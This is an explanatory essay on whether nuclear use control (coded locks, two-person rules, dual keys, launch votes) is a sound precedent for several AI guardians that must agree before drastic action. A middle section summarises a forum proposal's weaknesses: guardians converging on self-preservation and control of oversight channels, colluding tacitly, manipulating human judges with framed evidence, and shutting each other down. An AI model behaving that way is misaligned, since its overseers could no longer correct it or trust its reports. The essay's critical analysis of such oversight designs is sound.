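# Nuclear use control and AI guardians that must agree: where the precedent breaks down

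## Nuclear use control and the proposal for several AI guardians

Nuclear use control is the set of devices and procedures that allow authorised use of nuclear weapons and prevent or delay unauthorised use. Its best-known parts are coded locks on the weapons, crews that work in pairs, and launch arrangements in which two governments each hold a key. They are meant to stop any single officer, ally or thief from setting off a nuclear weapon.

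Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a similar arrangement for guardians, which are highly capable AI systems with the task and the power to protect humanity from catastrophe. A guardian could take protective action, meaning a drastic step to stop a catastrophe, such as disabling a laboratory or closing borders. Few people would trust one machine with that power, so the proposal is for several guardians, none of which may take protective action until a set number of them agree. Nobody has built a guardian, and nobody can yet test how a group of them would behave, so the case for having several relies on precedent, usually the control of nuclear weapons.

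### Locks, pairs and keys

*Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Department of Defense manual, defines use control as the measures that allow authorised use of nuclear weapons and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A lock that slows a thief gives security forces time to retake the weapon. The chapter also counts security, safety rules and working procedures as part of use control. Some warheads carry equipment that lets a crew disable them, or sensors that detect tampering and automatically wreck critical parts. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a later department handbook, makes clear that not every weapon has every feature.

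A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces how the locks improved. The first electromechanical models, in the early 1960s, took a four-digit code from a handheld device and allowed unlimited guesses. That was enough to stop a rogue officer, who would not have time to try every combination, but not a thief, who would. Later models used longer codes and limited the number of attempts. From the 1980s, some could also disable the warhead violently.

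President Kennedy ordered PALs for Europe in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The order covered all nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to the commands of NATO, the Western military alliance, whether American or allied forces held them. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had already stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached a memorandum that set out four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

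- stop a single psychotic individual;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already gave some protection against a psychotic individual, and that no lock then available could fully protect against the seizure of a weapon. Elliott concludes that the first PALs appear to have served mainly to keep American control over weapons on foreign soil. "Unauthorised" therefore had a definite meaning from the start, because the United States owned the weapons and kept the right to decide on their use. The locks were there to prevent anyone else from using them without its approval.

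The two-person rule controls people instead of hardware. It requires at least two cleared people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense also requires each of them to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act. The Air Force says the rule is meant to ensure that a lone individual cannot carry out a wrong act or procedure on a weapon, in a statement reproduced in *Two-man rule*, an online reference article from President and the Bomb.

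Elliott describes how the rule works in the launch centres for Minuteman, an American land-based missile. Each centre controls ten missiles and has a crew of two. When an order arrives, the crew opens a safe that needs a key from each member, checks the order against the codes inside, and turns two launch keys. The launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. The missiles launch immediately only if a second launch centre also agrees.

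The pair can still fail. Elliott cites Bruce Blair, an analyst of nuclear command, who found that launch centres once admitted visitors after little checking, sometimes as many as eight at a time with only two crew members to restrain them. The military has since tightened access. It also screens candidates for the pair through a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and removes those who later fall short from nuclear duties.

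Under a dual-key arrangement, two parties, often two states, must each release a weapon before anyone can use it. Britain hosted the clearest example, 60 American-built Thor missiles, between 1959 and 1963. The Royal Air Force (RAF) manned the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes a launch order that travelled down British and American chains of command at the same time. An RAF officer's key started the launch sequence and a US Air Force officer's key armed the warhead, so each government had a physical veto.

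The American and British vetoes were equal on paper, but the American one was weaker in practice. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault across the whole force. Another launch officer remembered devising ways round the dual key as "a game we all played", though apparently to find faults. The Thors never had PALs, and Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed them in a crisis. They regard an American launch against British wishes as virtually inconceivable, since only one American took part in the procedure.

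Under the NATO procedure that the Department of Defense set out in 1996, an American unit keeps custody of the weapon and hands it to an allied unit only when a valid order has come through both the alliance's chain of command and the American one. Both channels carry orders, and the procedure does not use a pair of keys.

### The always/never demand

Designers of nuclear use controls must meet two competing demands. A weapon must always work when a proper order has come, and must never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense notes that insiders call this the "always/never rule". In normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals reach the weapon, the department requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million.

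To meet those figures, engineers decide in advance how the weapon will fail. The barrier around the detonation system has gates, called stronglinks, that open only to a particular pattern of signals. Near them are weaklinks, components that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that break under heat or shock before the stronglinks do. A fire hot enough to get through the barrier will already have left the weapon inert, as the "never" half of the rule requires.

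Meeting the "always" half of the requirement can weaken control over the weapons, as it did with the Thor missiles. The first plan kept the warheads in storage, apart from the missiles. According to Twigge and Scott, making a missile operational would take 57 hours if the warheads were in a central store, 24 hours if they were at the main bases, and 15 minutes if they were permanently fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 the British and American governments chose to fit the warheads, which removed the separate layer of control that storage had provided. An American official had warned the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, that the "only real control" the United States would then have was one of the firing keys.

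Wiesner saw the same tension in PALs. A locked weapon would not work if the combination failed to arrive from a higher headquarters, so he assured Kennedy that commanders could always give it to the American officer in the field if circumstances demanded it. Doing so would have restored readiness but given up most of the control that the locks added. Elliott treats every safeguard as a trade-off between usability and security.

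### From one guardian to several

People want a guardian because they fear that powerful AI will spread the means of mass destruction. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability) argues that broad access to AI that can create better AI and novel weapons is unlikely to stay stable. It attributes older balances of power to rulers' dependence on the people they governed and to the limited information and force available to would-be oppressors. If advanced AI removes those limits, a single centre of control looks better than it used to, compared with a world of many well-armed parties.

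*Resilience via fragmented power* addresses a related worry, that some AI system will gather too much power, and looks for the equivalent of a police force or an immune system. The simplest candidate for this guardian is one very powerful AI system that uses its power only to stop others from accumulating power. It would not interfere with ordinary uses of AI, such as an assistant planning its user's holiday.

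The same essay gives two reasons not to rely on this. Someone must succeed in building a well-aligned system, one that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend, and the first organisation to develop a powerful system must want to give it the policeman's job. If either condition fails, nothing can correct the result, because a guardian strong enough to restrain everyone else is also strong enough to resist correction. Even a well-meaning guardian would be what engineers call a single point of failure, since it might be mistaken about a threat and have no equal to point this out.

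*All Watched Over* (2026) also objects on political grounds. It argues that if people want a decentralised future, no single entity should be in charge, not even an AI, and that a model's good character is no substitute for a democratic process. The essay attributes the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents.

The idea of having AI systems check one another was already familiar. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a company, and who might get the candidates to evaluate and criticise one another. With the right arrangement, no single AI system would need to be safe on its own. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* goes further and rejects the claim that advanced systems would inevitably collude. It predicts that people could use several imperfectly aligned systems on one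 another in ways that suppress deception.

A speculative forum post from early 2026 developed these hints into a design for several AI guardians. Different organisations would build them, with different architectures and separate training. The guardians would be roughly equal in capability and designed to monitor and audit one another. No guardian would have authority to act alone, significant actions would need agreement among several, and the others would scrutinise any guardian that deviated. The guardians could cause a catastrophe only if more than half of them turned to harmful behaviour, hid it from the others, coordinated over a long period and set off no alarm. The post also predicts that greater capability would help the guardians monitor one another, since a more capable system is better at detecting deception as well as practising it.

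According to the post, safety under this design requires only that the guardians' failures not be perfectly correlated. That condition is too weak. If a second guardian repeats nine out of ten of the first one's errors, their failures are not perfectly correlated, but the second guardian catches only one in ten of those errors.

The author is candid about the rest, professes no confidence that the idea works and still less that anyone could implement it, and concedes four weaknesses:

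- Separately built systems may arrive at the same intermediate goals, such as preserving themselves, gaining influence or controlling the channels of oversight. Independent development would then buy little.
- Guardians may coordinate without exchanging a message, by responding to the same environment, the same economic signals or the same predictable human reactions.
- Humans would have to settle disputes between guardians, and an advanced system may be better than its rivals at framing the evidence, or may bury the judges in complexity. This moves the problem without removing it.
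- Guardians that can shut one another down may do so by mistake or pre-emptively, and the safeguard could become an arms race.

These concessions deal mostly with guardians that do harm. The post has much less on guardians that fail to prevent harm, and even lists "structural stalemates" among the things its design would rely on. This is because it takes constitutional government as its precedent, where a blocked law usually leaves things as they were.

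### The argument from the nuclear precedent

Nuclear use control looks like a closer match to the proposal for several AI guardians than a parliament does. It deals with catastrophic power, works through physical devices, and requires two or more people to consent at the moment of use.

1. Use control has kept the power to use nuclear weapons out of any one person's hands.
2. Plural guardians have the same structure, since no guardian can take drastic action without the agreement of others.
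3. Plural guardians would therefore be similarly safe.

The historical claim is mostly correct but more limited than it seems. In the United States the President alone can order nuclear use, so the locks and two-person rules restrain the people who carry out the order but not the person who gives it. They also protect far better against one person than against several. Elliott judged that a small group of officers with the right clearances and positions could launch, disable or steal a weapon, and that this will probably always be true.

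Doubts about the wider comparison between AI and nuclear weapons are common. More than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy met in Washington in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records their finding that the analogy is "informative and incomplete". They noted that governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies drive AI, and that the catastrophic risks of nuclear use are much better understood than those of AI. These broad differences between the fields may not undermine the argument for several AI guardians, because it borrows only the structure of nuclear use control. The argument then depends on whether that structure is the same in both cases.

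In a hypothetical case, three guardians, A, B and C, suspect that a laboratory will release an engineered pathogen within six hours. They can disable the laboratory and halt travel across the region. The agreement rule, which sets how many guardians must approve before they act, might require two or all three. If they act on a false suspicion, they commit a wrongful action that disables a lawful laboratory and strands the region's population. If the suspicion is true but too few of them approve, the pathogen gets out because of their failure to act.

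The claim that A, B and C have the structure of a launch crew hides five assumptions.

Under nuclear use control, a Minuteman crew receives an order and checks its codes, but someone else has already made the decision. The AI guardians A, B and C receive no order, so they have to work out for themselves whether the laboratory is dangerous and whether the danger justifies closing a region.

Nuclear use control assumes that doing nothing is safe. When one officer refuses to turn a key, the missile stays in its silo, which is where everyone wants it outside a war. The case of the AI guardians is different because the six hours continue to run while B and C withhold approval.

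It also assumes that the key-holders are independent. Weapon designers try to ensure this. The Department of Defense typically puts two different stronglinks, with different signal patterns, into each weapon, so that a flaw in one leaves the other intact. A, B and C may come from three companies and still misread the same laboratory records in the same way. That would be a shared error, a mistake that several guardians unintentionally make because of a common cause. They might also collude, which means coordinating in a way that defeats the purpose of asking each of them separately.

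The six hours allowed to A, B and C are much longer than the Thor missile's 15-minute launch sequence, but they have to cover work that a Thor crew did not do. The crew checked equipment, fuelled the missile and authenticated an order, and could hold the countdown at eight minutes or at two. It did not have to find out whether a war had begun. A, B and C must do the equivalent of that, and any human who wants to review their conclusion has only the time that remains.

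Finally, the comparison assumes that those who act need a code held by someone else. American missile crews cannot launch without a code sent to them from elsewhere, and the Department of Defense does not allow the signal that expresses human intent to be stored in the weapon; a person has to enter it. The guardians' equivalent would be an outside key-holder, a separate person or body whose code or consent they need in order to act. The forum proposal has human judges for disputes but no such key-holder. If A, B and C already control everything they need to disable the laboratory, only they enforce the rule that they must agree.

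## Checking that an order is genuine and judging that an action is right

A second key-holder can either check that an order is valid or judge whether the action is warranted. An order is valid if it came from somebody entitled to give it and arrived unaltered. A bank clerk who compares the signature on a cheque with the one on file is checking validity, and isn't responsible for judging whether the customer should make the purchase.

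With both American launch crews and multiple AI guardians, a second party must agree before anything happens. But the crews check whether an order is valid, while the guardians would have to judge whether an action is right.

### From the President to the launch crew

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares launch authority in the nine nuclear-armed states and traces the written rule giving the American President sole authority to a 1948 policy paper. The network of perhaps 250 systems that carries warnings and orders still "supports the President's exercise of nuclear employment authority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

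If that network detected an attack, the President would hold an emergency call with the defence secretary and the country's top officers, who would assess the threat and explain the options. They could argue about the merits there. But the President does not need the agreement of the military or of Congress, and neither can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Once the President has decided, the order travels as follows:

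1. The President chooses a strike plan, usually from the book in the "football", a satchel that a military aide carries, and contacts the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.
2. An officer there issues a challenge code. The President replies from a card known as the "biscuit", reportedly with two letters of the military alphabet.
3. The centre turns the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. It contains proof that the order is legitimate, the plan, the timing, and the codes that unlock missiles and warheads.
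4. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, passes the message to the units.
5. At least two people in each unit check the message against a sealed card and, if it matches, carry out the launch.

People along this path repeatedly check where the order came from. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authenticating codes, which certify that the sender is authorized to give the order, from enabling codes, which unlock the weapon. Neither kind of code indicates whether the order is wise.

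The same is true of the most senior officer. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. He said he would help authenticate the order and make sure the President was "fully informed".

William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, says that the order can bypass the secretary, who has no power to stop it, although many people suppose that the secretary must also agree. A 2016 fact sheet gave the secretary a role in establishing the order's "legality", but this meant only confirming that the order came from the President.

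Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty in the 1970s, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, which he could not have learned from a code card. In *NC3 Decision Making*, an essay on whether one person or a group should hold launch authority, Wellerstein (2019) thinks most people would agree that a soldier in a silo should not judge the president's sanity, and asks who should. In the American system, many people carry out a launch, but one person decides whether to order it. Wellerstein points out that a two-person rule is standard in every other nuclear weapons context.

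### What A, B and C would have to settle

The three guardians watching the suspect laboratory might have separate pieces of evidence instead of a coded message: purchase records for the DNA of a dangerous virus, a threatening message from an employee, and a sensor reading suggesting that the air filters shut off an hour ago. Each guardian must decide whether the records are real, whether the employee meant the threat, and whether the filters are only down for maintenance. It must then use those judgments to estimate how likely a release is.

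It must then decide whether disabling the laboratory and halting travel would be proportionate. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is true, *L* the harm that a release would do, *e* the share of that harm that the protective action would prevent, and *C* the cost of the action itself. If the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, acting is worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

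If a release would do 100 times as much harm as the action, and the action would prevent half of that harm, the guardians should act whenever the probability of a release is above 2 per cent. If a release would do only 10 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. A and B could both read the evidence correctly, put the probability at 5 per cent, and still vote differently because B thinks stranding a region's population is worse than A does.

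The formula also leaves out alternatives. A police visit might settle the question within two of the six hours, or an engineer might be able to seal the building without touching the region's airports. A guardian that finds the full protective action better than doing nothing may still be wrong to take it if one of these would be enough.

If two officers check the same message against the same card and get different answers, somebody has made a mistake or tampered with something. A and B, however, may disagree about the laboratory even though both have reasoned well.

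People could narrow the gap by fixing the threshold in advance and listing the measures guardians may take. Someone would still have to estimate the probability and decide whether the case is one the drafters had in mind.

### Soviet officers who may have had to judge

Events aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 offer some evidence that consenting to nuclear use can involve judgement. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces were pursuing the boat, which carried one nuclear torpedo. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) published the best-known account, by Vadim Orlov, who was aboard. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the pursuers and die without disgracing the navy. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to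 surface.

According to Peace News, Savitsky needed both men's consent to fire. Orlov describes no launch order from Moscow for them to authenticate. If they restrained their captain, they did so because they judged the situation differently from him.

It is uncertain whether they restrained Savitsky. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's account of the torpedo order "controversial". Peace News compared his account with those of two other Soviet officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, and found that in all three, Savitsky orders the crew to prepare the torpedo and then changes his mind. Peace News thinks Arkhipov probably played an important part in that change of mind.

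According to History News Network, Arkhipov told the story differently in an account he first gave in 1997. He said the submarine surfaced because its batteries were exhausted, and that the danger came afterwards. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, firing automatic cannons and shining searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov feared that Savitsky would order an emergency dive "without contemplation". Once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the planes had been shooting at it or around it.

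The National Security Archive reports that Arkhipov also played down his own role and resented the torpedo story as a slur on Soviet commanders. The evidence is less clear than the popular version, in which one officer's veto averted a nuclear war. Arkhipov was also Savitsky's superior in the flotilla, so his rank may have mattered as much as the need for his consent. Still, B-59 is probably the best nuclear example of several people judging whether to act, and its officers were in a position much closer to that of A, B and C than a Minuteman launch crew is.

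Perimeter, a last-resort system that the Soviet Union built and Russia apparently still uses, is harder to classify. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes a 2009 interview with David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book about the system. Hoffman said that a Soviet leader who did not know whether missiles were really coming could switch it on. If an attack then wiped out the leadership, three duty officers in a deep bunker "would have to decide" whether to fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles. Earlier accounts described the system as fully automatic, and experts still disagree about how much of the decision it leaves to people.

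Lewis and Tertrais list three conditions for its use: somebody has activated the system, nuclear weapons have detonated on Russian territory, and all contact with the political and military authorities has been lost. These are questions of fact. If the officers only have to confirm them, others have already decided that retaliation is warranted, and the officers are only checking that the time for it has come. If Hoffman's "decide" has its usual meaning, the officers could confirm all three conditions and still decline to retaliate.

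As with Perimeter, people might ask less of guardians by writing down the conditions for protective action beforehand. But a nuclear explosion on one's own territory is far easier to confirm than a plan inside a laboratory to release a pathogen. A, B and C would not have equally good evidence of such a plan until after the pathogen had been released.

### Committees with launch authority

Some nuclear-armed states reportedly give more than one person a say in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The table follows Lewis and Tertrais (2019) and Wellerstein (2019).

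| State | Who takes part | What the others appear to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and military chiefs, by consensus or, failing that, by majority | Judge |
| Israel | The prime minister and the defence minister | Judge, or possibly only authenticate |
| Russia | The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, at least two of whom must act | Unclear |
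| India | The prime minister, with a council of ministers | Advise |
| China | The Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping | Probably advise |
| France | The president, and a general on the president's staff who enters his own code | Authenticate |

Wellerstein understands that both Israeli ministers must assent, and that another minister steps in when one person holds both posts, but Lewis and Tertrais cannot tell whether the second Israeli authority approves the decision or merely confirms the order. Nobody outside the Russian system seems to know whether the president must be one of the two authorities.

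A second approval can disappear without any change in the rules. In China, according to Wellerstein, the heads of two civilian committees must both initiate nuclear use. One man heads both committees, so in practice he decides alone.

Pakistan is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nuclear states never divide the decision. One source compared its committee to a board of directors when speaking to Lewis and Tertrais, and its voting procedure is the kind of agreement rule that multiple guardians would need. Wellerstein is less sure and thinks the prime minister alone may hold the authority in practice. None of the states in the table has used a nuclear weapon in war, so there is no record of how such a committee behaves when it has to decide.

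### The duty to refuse

American officers also have a legal duty that goes beyond checking codes. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that they must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". Officers can use the codes to confirm that an order came from competent authority, but not that it is legal. The law of armed conflict requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians. Judging whether an attack meets these requirements raises questions close to those about the laboratory.

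This duty may not restrain a president much. Nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully prevent nuclear use once the President has ordered it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). That is hard to reconcile with a duty to refuse, unless one assumes the order is lawful. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to refusal. Wellerstein adds that the law is open to interpretation and that the United States has long considered many forms of nuclear use compatible with it.

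A launch crew is also badly placed to judge whether an order is right. The message it receives contains a plan, a time and codes, from which the crew can learn little about why the President gave the order. Lewis and Tertrais note that at least one submarine captain has indicated he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime. He would then be judging the order, but whether a crew does this would depend on its captain.

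Wellerstein asks people who take comfort in such refusals why they do not make the military's veto official. An official veto would weaken civilian control of nuclear weapons, but nobody should count on an unofficial one in a crisis.

### One decider or several

In July 2025, a group that included 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts, according to UChicago News, called on all nuclear-armed states to adopt a "two-person rule" under which at least two people are involved in any decision to use nuclear force. Their declaration, *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025), also calls for more time to determine whether information is reliable and whether using force would be prudent.

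The signatories borrowed the name of an existing rule, under which American crews have worked in pairs for decades, but asked for something the United States does not have. The President can order an attack without what Rudesill, in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, calls a "second vote". The word "involved" is loose, though, and a state might claim to satisfy it with an adviser who has no veto.

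Wellerstein reviews several stricter versions that Americans have proposed. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require the consent of the next two people in the line of presidential succession, who could refuse for any reason. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the Attorney General certify that the order is legal and within the President's authority.

Serious arguments favor leaving the decision with one person. Russian land-based missiles could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines might take half that time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the warning and choose a response. A second decider might be unreachable or might hesitate. An enemy who knew that two people had to agree could try to kill one of them, and if that looked easy, the threat of retaliation would deter less.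 With a single decider, voters also know whom they have entrusted with the decision.

A second decider would not necessarily be more cautious. Wellerstein notes that Cold War presidents several times held back more hawkish military advisers, and that individual members of Congress have often been more eager for war than the President.

The argument from speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way, but the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that there would be time to include several people in the vast majority of scenarios. The Gronlund proposal allows for the exceptions by returning sole authority to the President if the other two could not be reached in a reasonable time. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries regard more collective systems as less credible. Sole authority therefore looks defensible for retaliation under attack but much harder to defend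 for a first strike.

Very little of this defence would support a single guardian. The argument from speed might, but guardians are not elected. The laureates' successors would probably object to several guardians as well. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* reports that a further assembly in July 2026 called for decisions about war, peace and human survival to stay under meaningful human control.

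### Juries, courts and cabinets

There are better precedents for shared judgement outside the missile force, such as the criminal jury, whose members must agree on what the evidence shows. The law sets the standard of proof, so jurors do not have to decide how sure they need to be. But a jury considers a past event, after lawyers for both sides have tested the evidence. A, B and C would have to predict what a laboratory is about to do, with nobody arguing the laboratory's side.

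A panel of judges can forbid an act before anyone commits it, and must usually give reasons that a higher court can examine. Rudesill cites American law on foreign intelligence surveillance, and a similar statute on covert action, as proof that set procedures can leave room for urgent defence. But judges rely on others to bring them cases, whereas the guardians would detect the threat, assemble the evidence, rule on it and carry out the ruling themselves.

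A cabinet's task is the closest to the guardians', because ministers choose between uncertain courses of action and weigh the drawbacks of each. Rudesill thinks a decision to use nuclear weapons today would probably resemble the decision to launch the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden more than a response to a surprise attack. The National Security Council, where the President meets senior officials, deliberated before that raid. During the Cold War, British ministers were reportedly supposed to decide on nuclear use together, although the prime minister could act for them.

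Cabinets seldom have a fixed rule for what counts as agreement, and a leader who can dismiss ministers can often get the answer he wants. Wellerstein suggests that small groups are more prone to groupthink, while members of large ones may each leave the responsibility to the others.

None of these bodies needs a lock to enforce the requirement that its members agree. Jurors cannot imprison a defendant themselves, and if they do not convict, the prison has no authority to hold the defendant. Pakistan may come closest to combining shared judgement with physical control. Its committee decides, and a former official says that the code enabling a weapon is divided between three people. On that account, the committee still depends on others to act, whereas A, B and C would both judge and act.

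## Preventing an act and having to act

Nuclear use controls can be strict because a weapon that nobody uses does no damage. AI guardians would have a harder task because they would have to hold back when a suspicion is false and act when it is true, using the same agreement rule for both.

### What happens when nobody does anything

A system's default state is the condition it stays in if nobody intervenes. A locked warhead stays in its bunker by default. A thief could take it or a fire could scatter its plutonium, but two officers' failure to agree will not make it explode. In October 2010, a control centre at F.E. Warren, an air base in Wyoming, lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports an Air Force spokesman's statement that the public was never in danger. Spokesmen have reason to be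 reassuring, but the claim is plausible because a missile that receives no command normally stays in its silo.

Suppose that A, B and C, the three guardians watching the suspect laboratory, lose contact with one another for the same 45 minutes. The interruption doesn't matter if the laboratory is harmless. But if somebody there is about to release a pathogen, the guardians have lost an eighth of their six hours, and if contact never returns, the pathogen gets out. Whether doing nothing is safe depends on whether the laboratory is harmless, which is what the guardians are trying to find out.

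Nuclear forces have not always had a safe default either. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a history of American launch authority, quotes the July 1945 directive ordering General Carl Spaatz to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Under that directive, the bombings would continue if the president did nothing. Truman had to order them to stop, and the default became safe only when each use needed a new order.

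### Why a bomb can be safe without anyone's help

The Department of Defense separates a weapon's reliability, the chance that it works as designed, from its safety, which is about how it fails. Safety relies mostly on passive features, which work without human help. They must meet the limits on premature detonation of one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime and one in a million in an accident. If a bullet or a blow sets off the chemical explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

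Designers can aim for such small numbers because a nuclear detonation needs an exact sequence of events that hardly ever happens by chance. Lightning and static do not produce the pattern of long and short pulses that opens a stronglink, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. On some weapons, a sensor also keeps the warhead from arming until it detects the acceleration of flight. Because the weaklinks break before the stronglinks do, most ways of wrecking a bomb make a nuclear explosion less likely.

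Engineers could give a guardian something like a weaklink, which might cut off its access to the laboratory's power supply and the region's airports whenever its evidence looked corrupted or it lost contact with the other guardians. That would prevent many wrongful actions. It would also guarantee a failure to act whenever the fault coincided with a real threat, and a person planning a release could cause the fault on purpose. A weaklink responds to the condition of the machine it sits in. That is enough for a bomb, because a broken bomb is safe, but a guardian's condition doesn't show whether the laboratory is dangerous.

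Missiles tolerate faults less well than warheads do. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer and long-standing critic of the Air Force, quotes a 1962 crew manual about an alarm which meant that roughly half the conditions for a launch were in place and that one more fault could start the countdown. The crew could block a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by making the missile calibrate itself. After that, according to Blair, the only remedy was for a security team to park a truck on the silo lid, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened. He says that teams did this several times during the Cold War.

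Doing nothing was not safe for those crews, but they knew which state they wanted to get back to, and somebody at the silo can now reach it by turning a key. The key operates a safety switch that opens a circuit, so a launch command cannot ignite the missile's first stage. Maintenance crews routinely use the switch when they enter a silo, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Safing U.S. Nuclear Missiles* (2015), proposed using it on the whole land-based missile force. Switching off A, B and C would also make them harmless, but it would leave the laboratory as it was.

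### Nuclear forces must also act

A serious objection to this contrast is that failure to act is also a danger for nuclear planners, who have spent decades designing against it. Preventing accidental detonation satisfies only half of the always/never rule. States keep nuclear weapons so that an enemy will expect retaliation, and an enemy who could switch off the whole force would have disarmed its owner.

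Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), describes three ways a force can behave when its leaders are dead or out of contact. It can fail safe, so that nobody can fire without a central order. It can fail deadly, so that the people who hold the weapons can fire them. Or it can fail impotent, so that it cannot fire when the state needs it to. The same physical condition may count as failing safe in peacetime and failing impotent in war.

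Narang argues that every nuclear state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point, and that the main difference is when. Pakistan probably keeps its weapons in storage in peacetime and would give its field units control of some of them early in a crisis, because it fears that Indian attacks could cut its communications. China appears to wait until very late, perhaps until after it has suffered a nuclear strike. British missile submarines carry everything they need to launch. Narang offers much of this as hypothesis, since states guard such arrangements closely, but it makes sense that the states most afraid of failing to act would be the earliest to give up the protection that locks provide against wrongful action.

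The same concern affects who is selected. The American screening programme removes people who might launch without an order. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the Air Force's public affairs staff, it also removes people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

### The Minuteman launch vote

The Minuteman force is the best-documented attempt to guard against both failures at once. After a crew has authenticated its order, the launch goes as follows:

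1. The crew uses the code in the order to enable the missiles, so that they will accept a launch command. An officer in charge of the codes compared this to cocking a pistol.
2. The two crew members turn a key and three switches at the same moment. On the older Minuteman II they turned two keys, which the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* puts 12 feet apart.
3. The turn sends a "launch vote" to the missiles. It can go to any number of missiles in the squadron, as a caption in the Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* explains, and is not confined to the ten that the crew looks after.
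4. The missiles launch when a vote has also come from a second crew or from an airborne command centre.

On the Minuteman II the whole sequence took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, and the missiles would have taken another 30 minutes to reach their targets.

A squadron has five launch centres, and two of the five crews are enough to launch, even if the other three are dead, cut off or unwilling.

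A crew can also try to stop a launch. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), which draws on the recollections of a retired Air Force sergeant, describes an "inhibit" command that blocks a launch. Crews tested it on every missile each day, using the real code, because the safety rules required proof that it worked. But a crew cannot use it to veto an order because, as Wiese explains, several launch centres together can override a centre that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

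If the ground crews stop responding, control can pass to an aircraft. According to The War Zone, the equipment prompts the crew for a response every six hours, and if none comes within ten minutes, the missiles become ready to accept a launch command from the air. Somebody must still send a valid code to launch them. Another launch centre can answer the prompt for a crew that does not respond. The airborne crew gains control only when the ground crews allow it or when a launch site has lost contact with them.

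The nuclear precedent offers a way to keep one reluctant participant from stopping the rest, and anyone designing an agreement rule for guardians should study it. It works because, once a valid order has arrived, a crew that blocks the launch is wrong by the rules of the system, and the other crews lose nothing by overriding it. But if guardian B refuses to close the region's borders, B may be the only one that has read the evidence correctly. Overriding B would then remove the protection that people wanted from having three guardians.

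### Before the harm or after it

The timing also differs, because retaliation follows an attack, whereas protective action has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. A deterrent force protects in advance by making an enemy expect a reply, and it can still make that reply hours or days late. Narang describes China's force as built to absorb a nuclear strike and respond afterwards. But if A, B and C disable the laboratory a day after the pathogen has escaped, they have achieved very little.

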